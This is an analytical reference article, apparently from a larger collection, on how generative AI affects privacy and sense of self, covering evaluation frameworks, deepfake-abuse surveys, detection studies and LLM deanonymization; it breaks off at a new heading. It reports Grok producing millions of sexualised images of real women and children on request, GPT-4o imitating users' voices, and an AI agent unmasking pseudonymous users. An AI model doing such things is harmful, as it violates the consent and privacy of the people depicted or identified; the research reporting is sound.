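# Generative AI's effects on personal privacy, identity and sense of self

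## What the 2023 framework asks evaluators to measure

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of existing material, much of which concerns real people. Users can turn a few photographs of someone into a deepfake, an image or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. They can also use a short recording to make a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like the speaker. Language models can infer private facts about people from what they wrote for other purposes. People who draft text or think through a question with a chatbot may also end up with opinions they would not have reached alone.

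Writers on the subject often conflate privacy, personal autonomy and sense of self. Privacy concerns who gets to know, see or use the details of a person's life. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to form their own views and act on them. Sense of self is a person's understanding of who they are, including some control over how they appear to others. Damage to any of these is hard to evaluate because it happens to people and not inside the software. An engineer can count how often a model repeats a phone number from its training data, but that count doesn't measure what happened to the number's owner afterwards.

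In June 2023, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, the researcher Zeerak Talat and their colleagues proposed a list of effects to evaluate, in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They saw that there was no official standard for which social effects of generative AI to evaluate or how to evaluate them. To work towards a standard, they brought thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government into two workshops. In the first, participants listed possible effects of each kind of output. In the second, they asked whether anyone could evaluate the grouped effects, what methods existed and where those methods fell short.

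The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 9 June 2023 and revised it three days later. The latest version there dates from 28 June 2024. The text then appeared in December 2025 as the chapter *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*.

### Base systems and society

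The framework has two levels. Base-system evaluation tests a model, or a component such as its training data, before anyone has chosen a use for it. It has seven categories: bias, stereotypes and representational harms; cultural values and sensitive content; disparate performance across groups; privacy and data protection; financial costs; environmental costs; and the labour of preparing data and moderating content. Society-level evaluation covers a system's effects on people and institutions once it is in use. It has five categories: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

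The framework covers privacy at two levels. At the base level, privacy mostly means leakage, meaning whether a model has memorised personal data and whether an attacker can extract it. At the society level, "Personal Privacy and Sense of Self" is a heading under trustworthiness and autonomy, alongside trust in media and overreliance on a system's outputs.

The third target of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) is a system's effect on the society, economy and natural environment around it. Examples include effects on labour markets, political polarisation, and data centres' use of water from nearby sources. Economists already count jobs and utilities already meter water, but there is no similar ready-made count for sense of self.

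### The passage on privacy and sense of self

Solaiman and colleagues describe privacy as control over information about oneself, so they link it with autonomy. In the base-system part of the framework, they also treat privacy as contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term for the idea that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which a person gave it. For example, a patient who freely describes a symptom to a doctor has not agreed to let an advertiser hear about it.

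Neither definition quite fits a deepfake. A fabricated nude reveals no true fact about the woman it shows and moves no confidential information from one setting to another, but it takes away her control over how she appears to other people. If the passage covers that loss at all, it does so under "sense of self", which is one reason the lack of a definition for that phrase matters.

The framework distinguishes privacy violations from harm. If a company trains an image model on a private photograph without the consent of the person in it, it has violated that person's privacy, even if no user ever retrieves the photograph and the person never feels any consequence. Evaluators therefore need to measure harm as well as violations, since a count of violations doesn't show how serious the consequences were. Complaints alone undercount violations, because some are never discovered.

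Solaiman and colleagues tell evaluators to look for lost opportunities, damaged reputations, and shifts in power and in expectations. These consequences are reasonable to look for but hard to establish. A job applicant rarely learns why an employer turned her down, so even if a fake video of her was circulating at the time, she can seldom show that it was the reason. Shifts in expectations are harder still to establish because they can affect people whom nobody has copied. For example, someone might stop posting photographs of herself for fear of what strangers might do with them, even though nobody has misused any.

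The remedies are opt-in (using a person's data only after they agree), opt-out (removing it when they object), refusal, and collective action. Opting in or out works best for training data. It does much less to stop someone from making a deepfake of an acquaintance, because they can supply a photograph of the acquaintance even if the model never trained on that person's face.

Solaiman and colleagues name no metric for any of this, and they never define "sense of self". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why the missing definition matters more than the missing metrics. They argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long dealt with, and they set out four levels: a broad background concept, a precise version of that concept, the instruments that measure it, and the measurements themselves. The framework leaves "sense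 of self" as a background concept, so two research teams could publish tests of it that measure different things, with no way to tell which was right.

The framework also puts sexual imagery, replicated voices and audio fraud under other headings, and lists non-consensual sexual images as a form of violence. That makes sense for sorting harms by type, but this reference treats these cases together because the victims share a complaint. Whether a woman is shown in a fabricated nude or a man's cloned voice is used to ask his mother for money, someone else has taken over how the victim appears to people who know them.

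### A definition from philosophy

*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) gives a fuller account of the self by contrasting two views. On the individual view, the self is an enclosed "I" that persists over time with fixed interests. On the relational view, which the paper favors, the self is a process in which people become who they are and form their preferences through their dealings with parents, friends, colleagues, institutions and tools. People are still individuals on this view, because these relationships make individuality possible.

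They then divide the self into three spheres and ask how generative AI might reach into each of them.

- **Externalised output** is what a person makes or sets going. A student who prompts a chatbot for an essay can hand in fluent text without the knowledge it contains, and it becomes unclear whether she can feel that the essay is hers or answer for what it says.
- **The contextual sphere** is the situation a person acts from, including their surroundings, calendar, messages and company. An assistant that has read all of these can tell its owner when to leave for a meeting. He saves attention, and he also stops making the small connections between address, map and diary that he used to make himself.
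- **Self-relating** is a person's relation to their own desires. A companion chatbot optimised for engagement can try one approach after another until it finds what keeps a user talking, and the user may come away with a desire that none of their other relationships would have produced.

In each of these cases, the system anticipates an initiative before the person has taken it, which the 2023 framework calls "interception." The framework describes two ways this could happen. An assistant might feed existing preferences back to its user until the user struggles to notice wanting something else. Or a system might exploit the fact that people change, and keep adapting to hold their attention. Evaluators who looked only for changed opinions would miss the first effect, because the user's opinions would have stopped changing.

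For autonomy, Schiller and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a person owns an action when they endorse the desire behind it. In his example, two addicts act on the same craving, but only one, the willing addict, approves of it. A fairly simple survey could ask users whether, on reflection, they stand by what the assistant wrote or chose. But a system that can shape a desire may also be able to shape the user's approval of it, and in that case a yes proves little. A controlled comparison with people who did not use the system would help more than self-report alone.

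*The Intercepted Self* is a conceptual paper with no data. It does not discuss deepfakes, though one of its arguments extends to them easily. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, Schiller and colleagues hold that being visible to other people from the outside is part of what makes someone a self. If so, a fabricated video that coworkers believe, or merely cannot forget, interferes with a person's selfhood, which is more basic than reputation. The weakness of this relational account is that it is too broad. Every friendship and every book shapes the self, so influence alone cannot count as an injury. Evaluators need a further condition, and the obvious candidate is consent, which the 2023 framework already uses for privacy.

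### How much evaluation has happened

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides the best count of what developers and outsiders report. Solaiman and Talat advised on the study, which uses the framework's seven base-system categories. The team collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. Annotators scored each one in every category, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. When two annotators independently scored the same item, they agreed in 333 of 390 cases. The team also interviewed ten people from model developers.

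Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The developers' figure appears to include reports published after release. Based on the study's quarterly figures, the release reports alone average about 0.56. Part of the gap comes from how the team gathered its sources. It found third-party work by searching for evaluations, so third parties with nothing to report would rarely turn up, whereas a developer's release counted even if it covered none of the categories. The scores also measure how fully a source describes its evaluation, so a developer that documented a severe leak in detail could earn a 3.

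Reporting on privacy was poor even by these low standards. Of the 186 release reports, 154 contained no privacy evaluation, compared with 93 that had none on sensitive content. Quarterly privacy scores averaged about 0.28 out of 3, and the score was zero for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025. Google averaged 1.27, OpenAI 0.47 and Anthropic 0.11. In a regression controlling for the type of organisation, its location, the openness of the model and the year, the odds of a higher privacy score were roughly 94 times lower for developers' reports than for third-party reports. Third-party reports were more detailed but covered privacy less often than sensitive content, with 162 entries compared with 1,388.

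Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy to a lack of reliable methods, which makes even well-intentioned efforts difficult. Their interviews suggest that incentives also contribute. One developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

All of this concerns the base level. Reuel and colleagues excluded society-level effects because they depend on how people deploy a model, which the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know. The study therefore has no score for "Personal Privacy and Sense of Self". Under privacy, it scored memorisation, leakage and resistance to attacks that extract personal data. A report could earn full marks for privacy without covering whether the model will make a fake nude from a stranger's photograph or imitate her voice.

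### A developer's test for copied voices

Some developers do test for likeness directly. The *GPT-4o System Card*, which OpenAI published in August 2024, describes the risks and safety tests of a model that can listen and speak. During testing, OpenAI observed rare instances in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The company restricted the model to preset voices made with actors and added a classifier, a separate program that checks the speech as it comes out and ends the conversation if the voice departs from the chosen preset.

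In OpenAI's internal test, the classifier caught every meaningful departure, both in English and in other languages. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one in twenty of its flags was false.

This result is useful evidence that GPT-4o, with the classifier running, will seldom speak in an unauthorised voice, at least for speech that resembles the test clips. It does not show how many people have had their voices copied, who copied them, or what happened afterwards. A fraudster can clone a voice with another company's tool, and the person whose voice he copies may never have used GPT-4o.

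## Surveys, complaint records and audits of deployed services

Some researchers survey people about how generative AI affects them, and others count what a deployed service has produced. The largest survey of adults on image-based sexual abuse is only partly about AI. For *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023, using panels run by the polling firm YouGov. Image-based sexual abuse means creating, taking or sharing intimate images of someone without their consent, or threatening to share them, and much of it involves real photographs and no AI.

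### What adults report

The team asked respondents whether, since they turned 18, anyone had done any of five things without their permission: photographed or filmed them nude, digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way, stolen a nude or sexual image of them, threatened to share one, or shared one. Overall, 22.6% reported at least one. The team weighted countries by population, so this figure depends heavily on the United States (24.2%) and Mexico (29.8%). In seven of the ten countries, the rate was below 19%.

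Men and women reported abuse at almost the same rate (22.7% and 22.3%), but women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health and twice as likely to say that the perpetrator had also abused them in other ways. At least one harm was reported by 61.4% of victims. The list of harms had no option for "no impact", and 74% of the 274 free-text answers that the team coded under "other" described no impact. Of all victims, 30.9% had told no one about the abuse.

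These figures for harm and for victims staying silent cover every kind of image-based abuse, so they don't measure the effects of deepfakes alone. Victims answered the follow-up questions about their most significant experience, which might have been a hidden camera or a former partner's threat.

Only one of the five questions covered the making of deepfakes, and 8.0% of respondents answered yes to it. That question could also cover images made without AI, such as a face pasted onto another body with ordinary photo-editing software. An earlier analysis of the same fieldwork, also led by Umbach, counted only people who had reported an altered image and said in follow-up questions that it was a deepfake video. By that measure, 1.2% of all respondents said that someone had made deepfake pornography of them. This figure excludes still images, including fake nudes made from ordinary photographs.

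### Errors in surveys of rare events

A few wrong answers can badly distort a rate as low as 1.2%. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 people surveyed have had a deepfake made of them, and all 20 say so. If 1% of the other 9,980 wrongly answer yes, because they misread the question, clicked carelessly or were joking, they add about 100 more. The survey results would then show about 120 victims, or 1.2%, when the true rate is 0.2%, and five out of six apparent victims would never have been targeted.

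In general, let *p* be the true rate, *s* the share of real victims who answer yes, and *f* the share of everyone else who wrongly answer yes. Then:

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Correcting for the same 1% error would lower the 22.6% total only to about 21.8%. A bigger sample would narrow the margin of error around 1.2% but would not remove the wrong answers. Nobody knows how large *f* was in this survey, but it can't have been much above 1.2%, because the mistaken yeses alone would then exceed all the yeses recorded.

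Surveys can also miss victims, and this error is just as hard to rule out. A woman who doesn't know about a fake image of herself will answer no. If only half of victims know about the image and nobody answers yes by mistake, a measured rate of 1.2% means a true rate of 2.4%. If both errors are present, the true rate is about 0.4%. The survey data don't show which case is closest to the truth. Asking people how they learned of the image would identify some mistaken yes answers, but not the victims who don't know.

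### Surveys of children and teenagers

The newest surveys of young people ask about AI more directly. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), a statement from February, reports that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. A fuller report from the same project, UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), gives a total of 1.1 million, but it covers only nine countries, so the lower figure doesn't indicate a decline.

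The child-safety nonprofit Thorn has run two relevant surveys in the United States, *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). The table lists them with the UNICEF report and the adult survey.

| Source | Sample | Experience asked about | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in ten countries, 2023 | Digitally altered nude or sexual image, since age 18 | 8.0% |
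| UNICEF Innocenti | About 9,000 internet users aged 12–17 in nine countries, 2024–2025 | Fake sexual image or video made with AI, in the past year | 2.0% (average of countries) |
| Thorn, first survey | 1,200 people aged 13–20 in the US, autumn 2024 | Deepfake nude made with "technology", ever | 6% |
| Thorn, second survey | 657 teenagers among 1,003 minors in the US, late 2025 | Victim of an AI deepfake nude | 4% |

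The fall from 6% to 4% in Thorn's surveys is weak evidence of a trend. The first figure was also 6% among teenagers alone, and the samples are so small that a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

UNICEF and its partners gave children the statement "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me" and asked how often this had happened in the past year. They counted every answer except "never" as a yes, including "rarely". The answers depended on what each child believed about how the image was made. UNICEF Innocenti warns that children may not know that such images of them exist, so the figures may be too low.

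The estimate of 1.1 million children is based on a small number of yes answers. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 children in each country, then multiplied each country's rate by its population of internet-using children. Brazil accounts for about 500,000 of the total, with a rate of 3%, or roughly 30 children in the sample. Rates ranged from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia. If 1% of untargeted children wrongly said yes, the true average would be about half the reported 2.0%. The error rate must have been lower than that in Montenegro, where only 0.4% of children said yes.

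The UNICEF surveys have one clear advantage over Thorn's: they drew nationally representative samples of households, whereas Thorn recruited minors through their caregivers from panels of people who had already volunteered to take surveys. Children in restrictive homes may be less likely to take part in such a panel. Bots may also fill in online questionnaires. Thorn used location checks, trick questions and daily reviews of written answers to remove them, but even a few that got through would matter when about 26 of 657 teenagers (4%) answered yes.

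In its first survey, Thorn asked respondents whether, "to the best of your knowledge", anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you". The highest rates, both 10%, were among boys aged 13 and 14 and women aged 18 to 20. The boys' rate represents only about 15 of the 146 surveyed in that age group, and Thorn called for further investigation of the result. A safer reading of these surveys is that sexual deepfakes of minors have affected a small but real share of teenagers in several countries, though that share is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

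### What people say about losing control of their image

Interviews can show why a fake image would trouble someone who knows it is fake, which rates don't. UNICEF's researchers and their partners interviewed more than 100 young people who had experienced sexual abuse through technology as children. One young woman from Montenegro described opening a picture during a school break. Someone using a fake Instagram profile had put her head on another body to "make it look like it was actually my photo, like it was me." Her complaint is about identity, because someone had used her face to misrepresent who she was.

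Another interviewee, from Brazil, spent years searching social media and Google every week for a sexual image of herself but never found it. Her case shows that the loss of control can continue without any sign that the image is circulating, and a count of published images would not include her case.

In its first survey, Thorn asked young people to explain in their own words why they thought deepfake nudes were harmful. Of those who considered them harmful, 31% mentioned emotional or psychological effects, 30% mentioned reputation, and 25% said viewers believe the images are real. A 15-year-old girl wrote that victims "can't just deny it because their face is most likely on it." But a 16-year-old girl thought the panic would end once everyone knew the image was fake, because it wasn't really the victim's body.

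Labelling an image as AI-made would undo much of the harm if the harm depends on viewers believing the image is real, but it would do little if the harm comes from the use of the person's face. Most of the respondents had never been targeted, though, so their answers are mainly evidence of what young people expect to feel.

The same limit applies to *Violation of my body*, in which Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of the respondents. They strongly opposed anyone making such images without consent and objected even more to sharing them. Some found it more acceptable to seek such images out. Most respondents objected to making an image even if nobody had shared it, which suggests that they see a wrong in the copying itself and not only in the damage to their reputation.

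### Who makes a complaint

Complaint records held by police forces, helplines and platforms avoid some of the problems of surveys because someone had to take the trouble to complain. But most victims of this kind of abuse never appear in them. In the 21 countries that UNICEF Innocenti covers, children reported fewer than 1% of cases of sexual abuse through technology to the police, a social worker or a helpline. In more than 40% of cases they told nobody, most commonly because they did not know where to go or whom to tell.

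Among adult victims in the ten-country survey, a much higher share, 38.8%, had made some kind of formal report. Umbach and colleagues counted asking a website or search engine to take down an image as a report, as well as contacting the police or an online safety agency, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Reporting was also far more common in Thorn's first survey than among the children UNICEF Innocenti covers. Of the 82 respondents who said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, 21% said they had gone to the police and 35% said they had reported the person to a platform. Of the 45 teenagers in this group, 30% said they had told the police. Perhaps American teenagers report deepfakes more readily than children elsewhere report other abuse. Or respondents who carelessly clicked yes to the first question may also have clicked yes to several of the follow-ups. With so few cases, a handful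 of such people would inflate every figure.

Complaint records on voice cloning have a different weakness. If a caller uses a man's cloned voice to persuade his mother to send money, she loses the money and makes the complaint, and the record may not mention her son. She may also not know whether she heard synthetic speech or a good impersonator. A fraud agency can therefore add up the losses from calls impersonating relatives without learning how many used a cloned voice or how many people had their voices copied.

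### Counting Grok's images

Researchers can find cases that victims don't know about by examining a service's output directly. They had an unusual chance to do this in the winter of 2025–2026 with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account on X to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. The account posted the results publicly, so researchers could examine them.

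The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that about 3 million of these images were sexualised. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days, starting on 29 December (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives the estimate of about 3 million.

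Because the sample was random, it is sound to scale its result up to the full set of images. With 20,000 images sampled, chance alone would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point either way, or the estimated total by about 30,000 images. Classification errors matter more, because any mistakes by the software and its human checkers carry over into the estimate, and a larger sample would not reduce them.

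The estimate for children is much less reliable, for the same reason as the 1.2% in the adult survey. CCDH estimated that 23,000 of the images were sexualised images of children, which is about 0.5% of the total, or around 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000. If the analysis had mistaken 50 young-looking adults for children, 0.25% of the sample, the true number would be half the estimate. If it had mistaken children for adults, the true number would be higher than the estimate.

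A separate analysis, the New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), reached a lower total. It reports more than 4.4 million images posted in nine days and conservatively estimates that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH's 65% also included men and children and covered two more days, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both analyses estimate well over a million sexualised images in less than two weeks.

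Neither figure is a count of images made without consent. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, and some images may have shown people who don't exist. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, Musk reposted generated images of himself and others in bikinis. He evidently didn't object to the images of himself, but the images alone don't show whether anyone had asked the other people. The question of consent doesn't arise for images of children. To measure consent among adults, researchers would need the original requests and some way of reaching the people in the photographs.

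The number of sexualised images also doesn't measure how many people were affected. Ten images might come from ten users who each depicted a different woman, or from one user who made ten pictures of his former girlfriend. The count would also exclude images that humiliate someone in a non-sexual way.

An audit of public posts also misses what people make in private. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app was still undressing people in photographs afterwards. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) traces the rise of other accessible tools for making deepfakes of people without their consent. If someone makes an image with such a tool and keeps it to himself, an audit of X won't find it, and the woman in it is unlikely to report it in a survey.

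### Where surveys and records disagree

The two kinds of evidence conflict most clearly on who is targeted. In the adult survey, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women said someone had made an altered sexual image of them. In Thorn's first survey, boys aged 13 and 14 reported deepfake nudes more than twice as often as girls of the same age. But at least 1.8 million of the Grok images showed women. That is more than half of CCDH's total for men, women and children, even though that total covers a longer period.

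Part of the conflict may come from wrong answers, if boys and men are more likely to answer jokingly or carelessly. The survey questions can also cover very different events, since a doctored picture shared among friends and a fake nude made by a stranger both count as a yes. Men in the adult survey were more likely than women to say they found their experience funny or flattering, and one Australian described his as "army boys who were having a laugh."

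Whether victims know about the images probably explains some of it too. Someone who uses a fake nude for blackmail has to show it to the victim or tell him about it, so victims of extortion nearly always know. Men in the adult survey reported more threats to share sexual images than women did. A woman whose picture a stranger alters for his own use may never find out. If men are more often blackmailed and women more often have their pictures altered in secret, surveys will overstate men's share of the victims. None of these surveys tested that explanation, and it wouldn't make the reports of boys and men false.

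The two kinds of evidence also can't be checked against each other because of their dates. The adult survey took place in 2023, and UNICEF's surveys of AI-made images took place in 2024 and 2025. Thorn's newest survey ended on 1 December 2025, about four weeks before the surge on X, so none of these surveys could have recorded the surge's effects. Researchers could now survey people about whether they had found such an image of themselves on X, but this would miss those who never looked.

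## Experiments on recognising copies, exposing identities and shifting opinions

Researchers running an experiment know in advance which voices are clones, who wrote an account's posts and which participants used a slanted writing assistant, so they can count errors that surveys and audits can only estimate. But experiments lose some realism. For example, someone listening to strangers' voices in a paid online study is in a different position from a mother who gets a frightened call in her son's voice.

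### Telling a copy from the person

A voice clone can pass for a particular person's voice or simply for a human one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people from two recordings of each, using a commercial tool from ElevenLabs.

In the identity task, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some clips were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83.3% of the time. The median rate of "same person" answers was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

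In the realness task, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time, averaging about five seconds, and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Listeners did better with longer and unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. These results don't show how well people would judge the voice of someone they know.

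Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got a weaker result with clones made from about four minutes of speech. Their 50 listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths and clicks from every recording, which may have deprived listeners of clues.

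They also found that good clones make people doubt real speech. Listeners who heard real voices alongside cruder synthetic ones judged 81% of the real voices to be human, compared with 62% for listeners who heard the same real voices alongside clones. Cloning could therefore hurt even people whose voices haven't been cloned, if others stop believing genuine recordings of them.

People can do worse than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to invent faces that matched real photographs in features such as background, lighting, gender and ethnicity. Their 110 participants judged the invented faces to be real more often than the real ones. Because the invented faces did not depict real people, this experiment tested realism rather than resemblance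 to a particular person. The team then tested AI-generated images of celebrities and concluded that these were also indistinguishable from photographs.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a video test from 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 clips from seven recent AI models. Each clip lasted five seconds and had no sound. People recognised 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other recent collections.

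| Study | Material | Real items judged real | Fakes judged fake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 67.4% | 60.8% | 64.1% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones, cleaned audio | 62% | 42% | 52% |
| Kramer and colleagues | Invented faces (model estimates) | 62% | 20% | 41% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video | 76.0% | 52.6% | 64.3% |

The share of fakes that people recognise means little without the share of real items they wrongly call fake, since someone who always answered "fake" would catch every fake. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% of fakes recognised in their study as near chance, but viewers called only 24% of the real videos fake, so they could partly tell the difference. In all four studies, people leaned towards believing what they saw or heard.

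Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that people with exceptional face-recognition skills spotted synthetic faces more often than ordinary participants did. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

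### How detectors work and where they fail

A detector is software that scores how likely a recording or image is to be AI-made. Its developers train a neural network on many labelled real and fake items until its scores separate the two groups, then test it on items it has not seen. If a video detector scores single frames, the testers average the scores over the clip.

Researchers usually summarise the results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real item:

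AUC = P(score of a random fake > score of a random real item)

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC only describes how well the detector ranks items, so anyone using the detector must still choose a threshold score above which it flags an item as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real items.

Deepfake detectors do very well on the academic collections their developers use as benchmarks. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material that circulated in 2024: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Most of it came from people who had asked the nonprofit checking service TrueMedia.org whether something was fake, or from posts that X users had flagged. The averages below cover three freely available detectors for each type of material.

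| Material | Average AUC, older benchmarks | Average AUC, 2024 material | Best commercial detector, 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their scores for the three video detectors show a smaller average fall, about 41%, but the detectors still perform close to chance.

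Two features of the test affect the comparison. People tend to submit items they can't judge themselves, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than an ordinary social media feed. When the team could not trace an audio clip's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This rule inflates the commercial detectors' score for audio.

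The human analysts who labelled the collection disagreed on fewer than 10% of items, and no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. But the analysts also searched for the original footage and consulted the work of professional fact-checkers, which a detector given only the file cannot do.

One explanation for the gap is shortcut learning, which *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) discusses. If all the fakes in a training collection share a type of compression, for example, a detector can score well by recognising the compression but will then fail on fakes without it. Small changes made to an image to evade detection can also defeat detectors that otherwise do well, according to *VendorBench-100* (2026).

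The 2026 results are no better. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on their new videos and got AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an older benchmark. On clips from commercial video generators, one detector scored 0.35, so it usually rated the real video as more suspicious than the fake. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, whereas the new clips were entirely synthetic. The test therefore shows that detectors trained on old fakes do poorly on new ones, but it doesn't measure how well a detector trained on current fakes would do. *Is this real?*, a comparison of people and software, found that software was better at spotting fake face images and people were better at spotting fake videos.

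Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items, and that a platform runs it on 10,000 videos, of which 1% are fake. It catches 90 of the 100 fakes and also flags 495 of the 9,900 real videos. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are fake, *t* the share of fakes it catches and *f* the share of real items it flags:

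share of alarms that are right = *t* × *p* / (*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

If half the videos were fake, about 95% of those flagged by the same detector would be fake. The detector can therefore be useful to a newsroom checking a few suspicious clips, even though it would wrongly flag hundreds of people's videos on a large platform. False positives distort surveys of rare events in the same way.

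Detection helps most when the harm depends on someone believing the fake, as when a caller uses a cloned voice to ask for money. It does little for the victim of a fake nude, who is harmed even when everyone knows the image is fake. People already knew, without a detector, that AI had made the pictures Grok's account posted on X. At most, a victim could show a detector's result to an employer as proof that an image is fake.

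In these cases, detectors also fall short because they look for signs of AI rather than a lack of consent. A detector would flag an AI-generated picture that a woman had made of herself but pass a real photograph that a former partner had stolen. To remove abusive images, a platform has to know who is in them and whether that person agreed.

### Working out who someone is

Language models can also expose people without copying them. Robin Staab and colleagues had earlier shown that a model can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. Such inferences can reveal private facts about someone whose name is already known, or help to identify someone who writes under a pseudonym.

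Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how often a model could name the person behind an online account. They used the accounts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked them to their LinkedIn profiles. Unmasking people who wanted to stay hidden would have been unethical, and the researchers needed to know the true identities to check the model's answers. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each account to an AI agent that could search the web.

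The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it correctly named 25% to 52% of them, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right.

The Hacker News figure is probably too high for people trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links an account to their LinkedIn profile has little reason to be careful about what they post from that account, and removing the link afterwards leaves years of remarks about jobs and cities in place. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

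The researchers also tested their agent on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed. Given 33 of these interviews, the agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the matches correct but could not fully verify them. These scientists had described their own research, which makes them easier to find than most people.

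In a larger experiment, the team matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles with a fixed procedure instead of letting an agent choose its own steps. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the procedure identified 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. According to Lermen and colleagues, the models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would. They do so at a lower cost, and cost was the main protection for people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to find.

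In most of these tests, every account had a match among the candidates, but in a search of the whole internet, an account would often have none. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9% of the matchable users with 90% of its answers correct, because it can withhold answers when confidence is low.

That estimate holds only if the method wrongly names someone for no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The researchers tested 5,000 such accounts, too few to confirm a rate that low. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, only about 4% of the names would be right. The rest would belong to people wrongly linked to a stranger's posts, which would harm their identity as well as their privacy.

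### Writing with a slanted assistant

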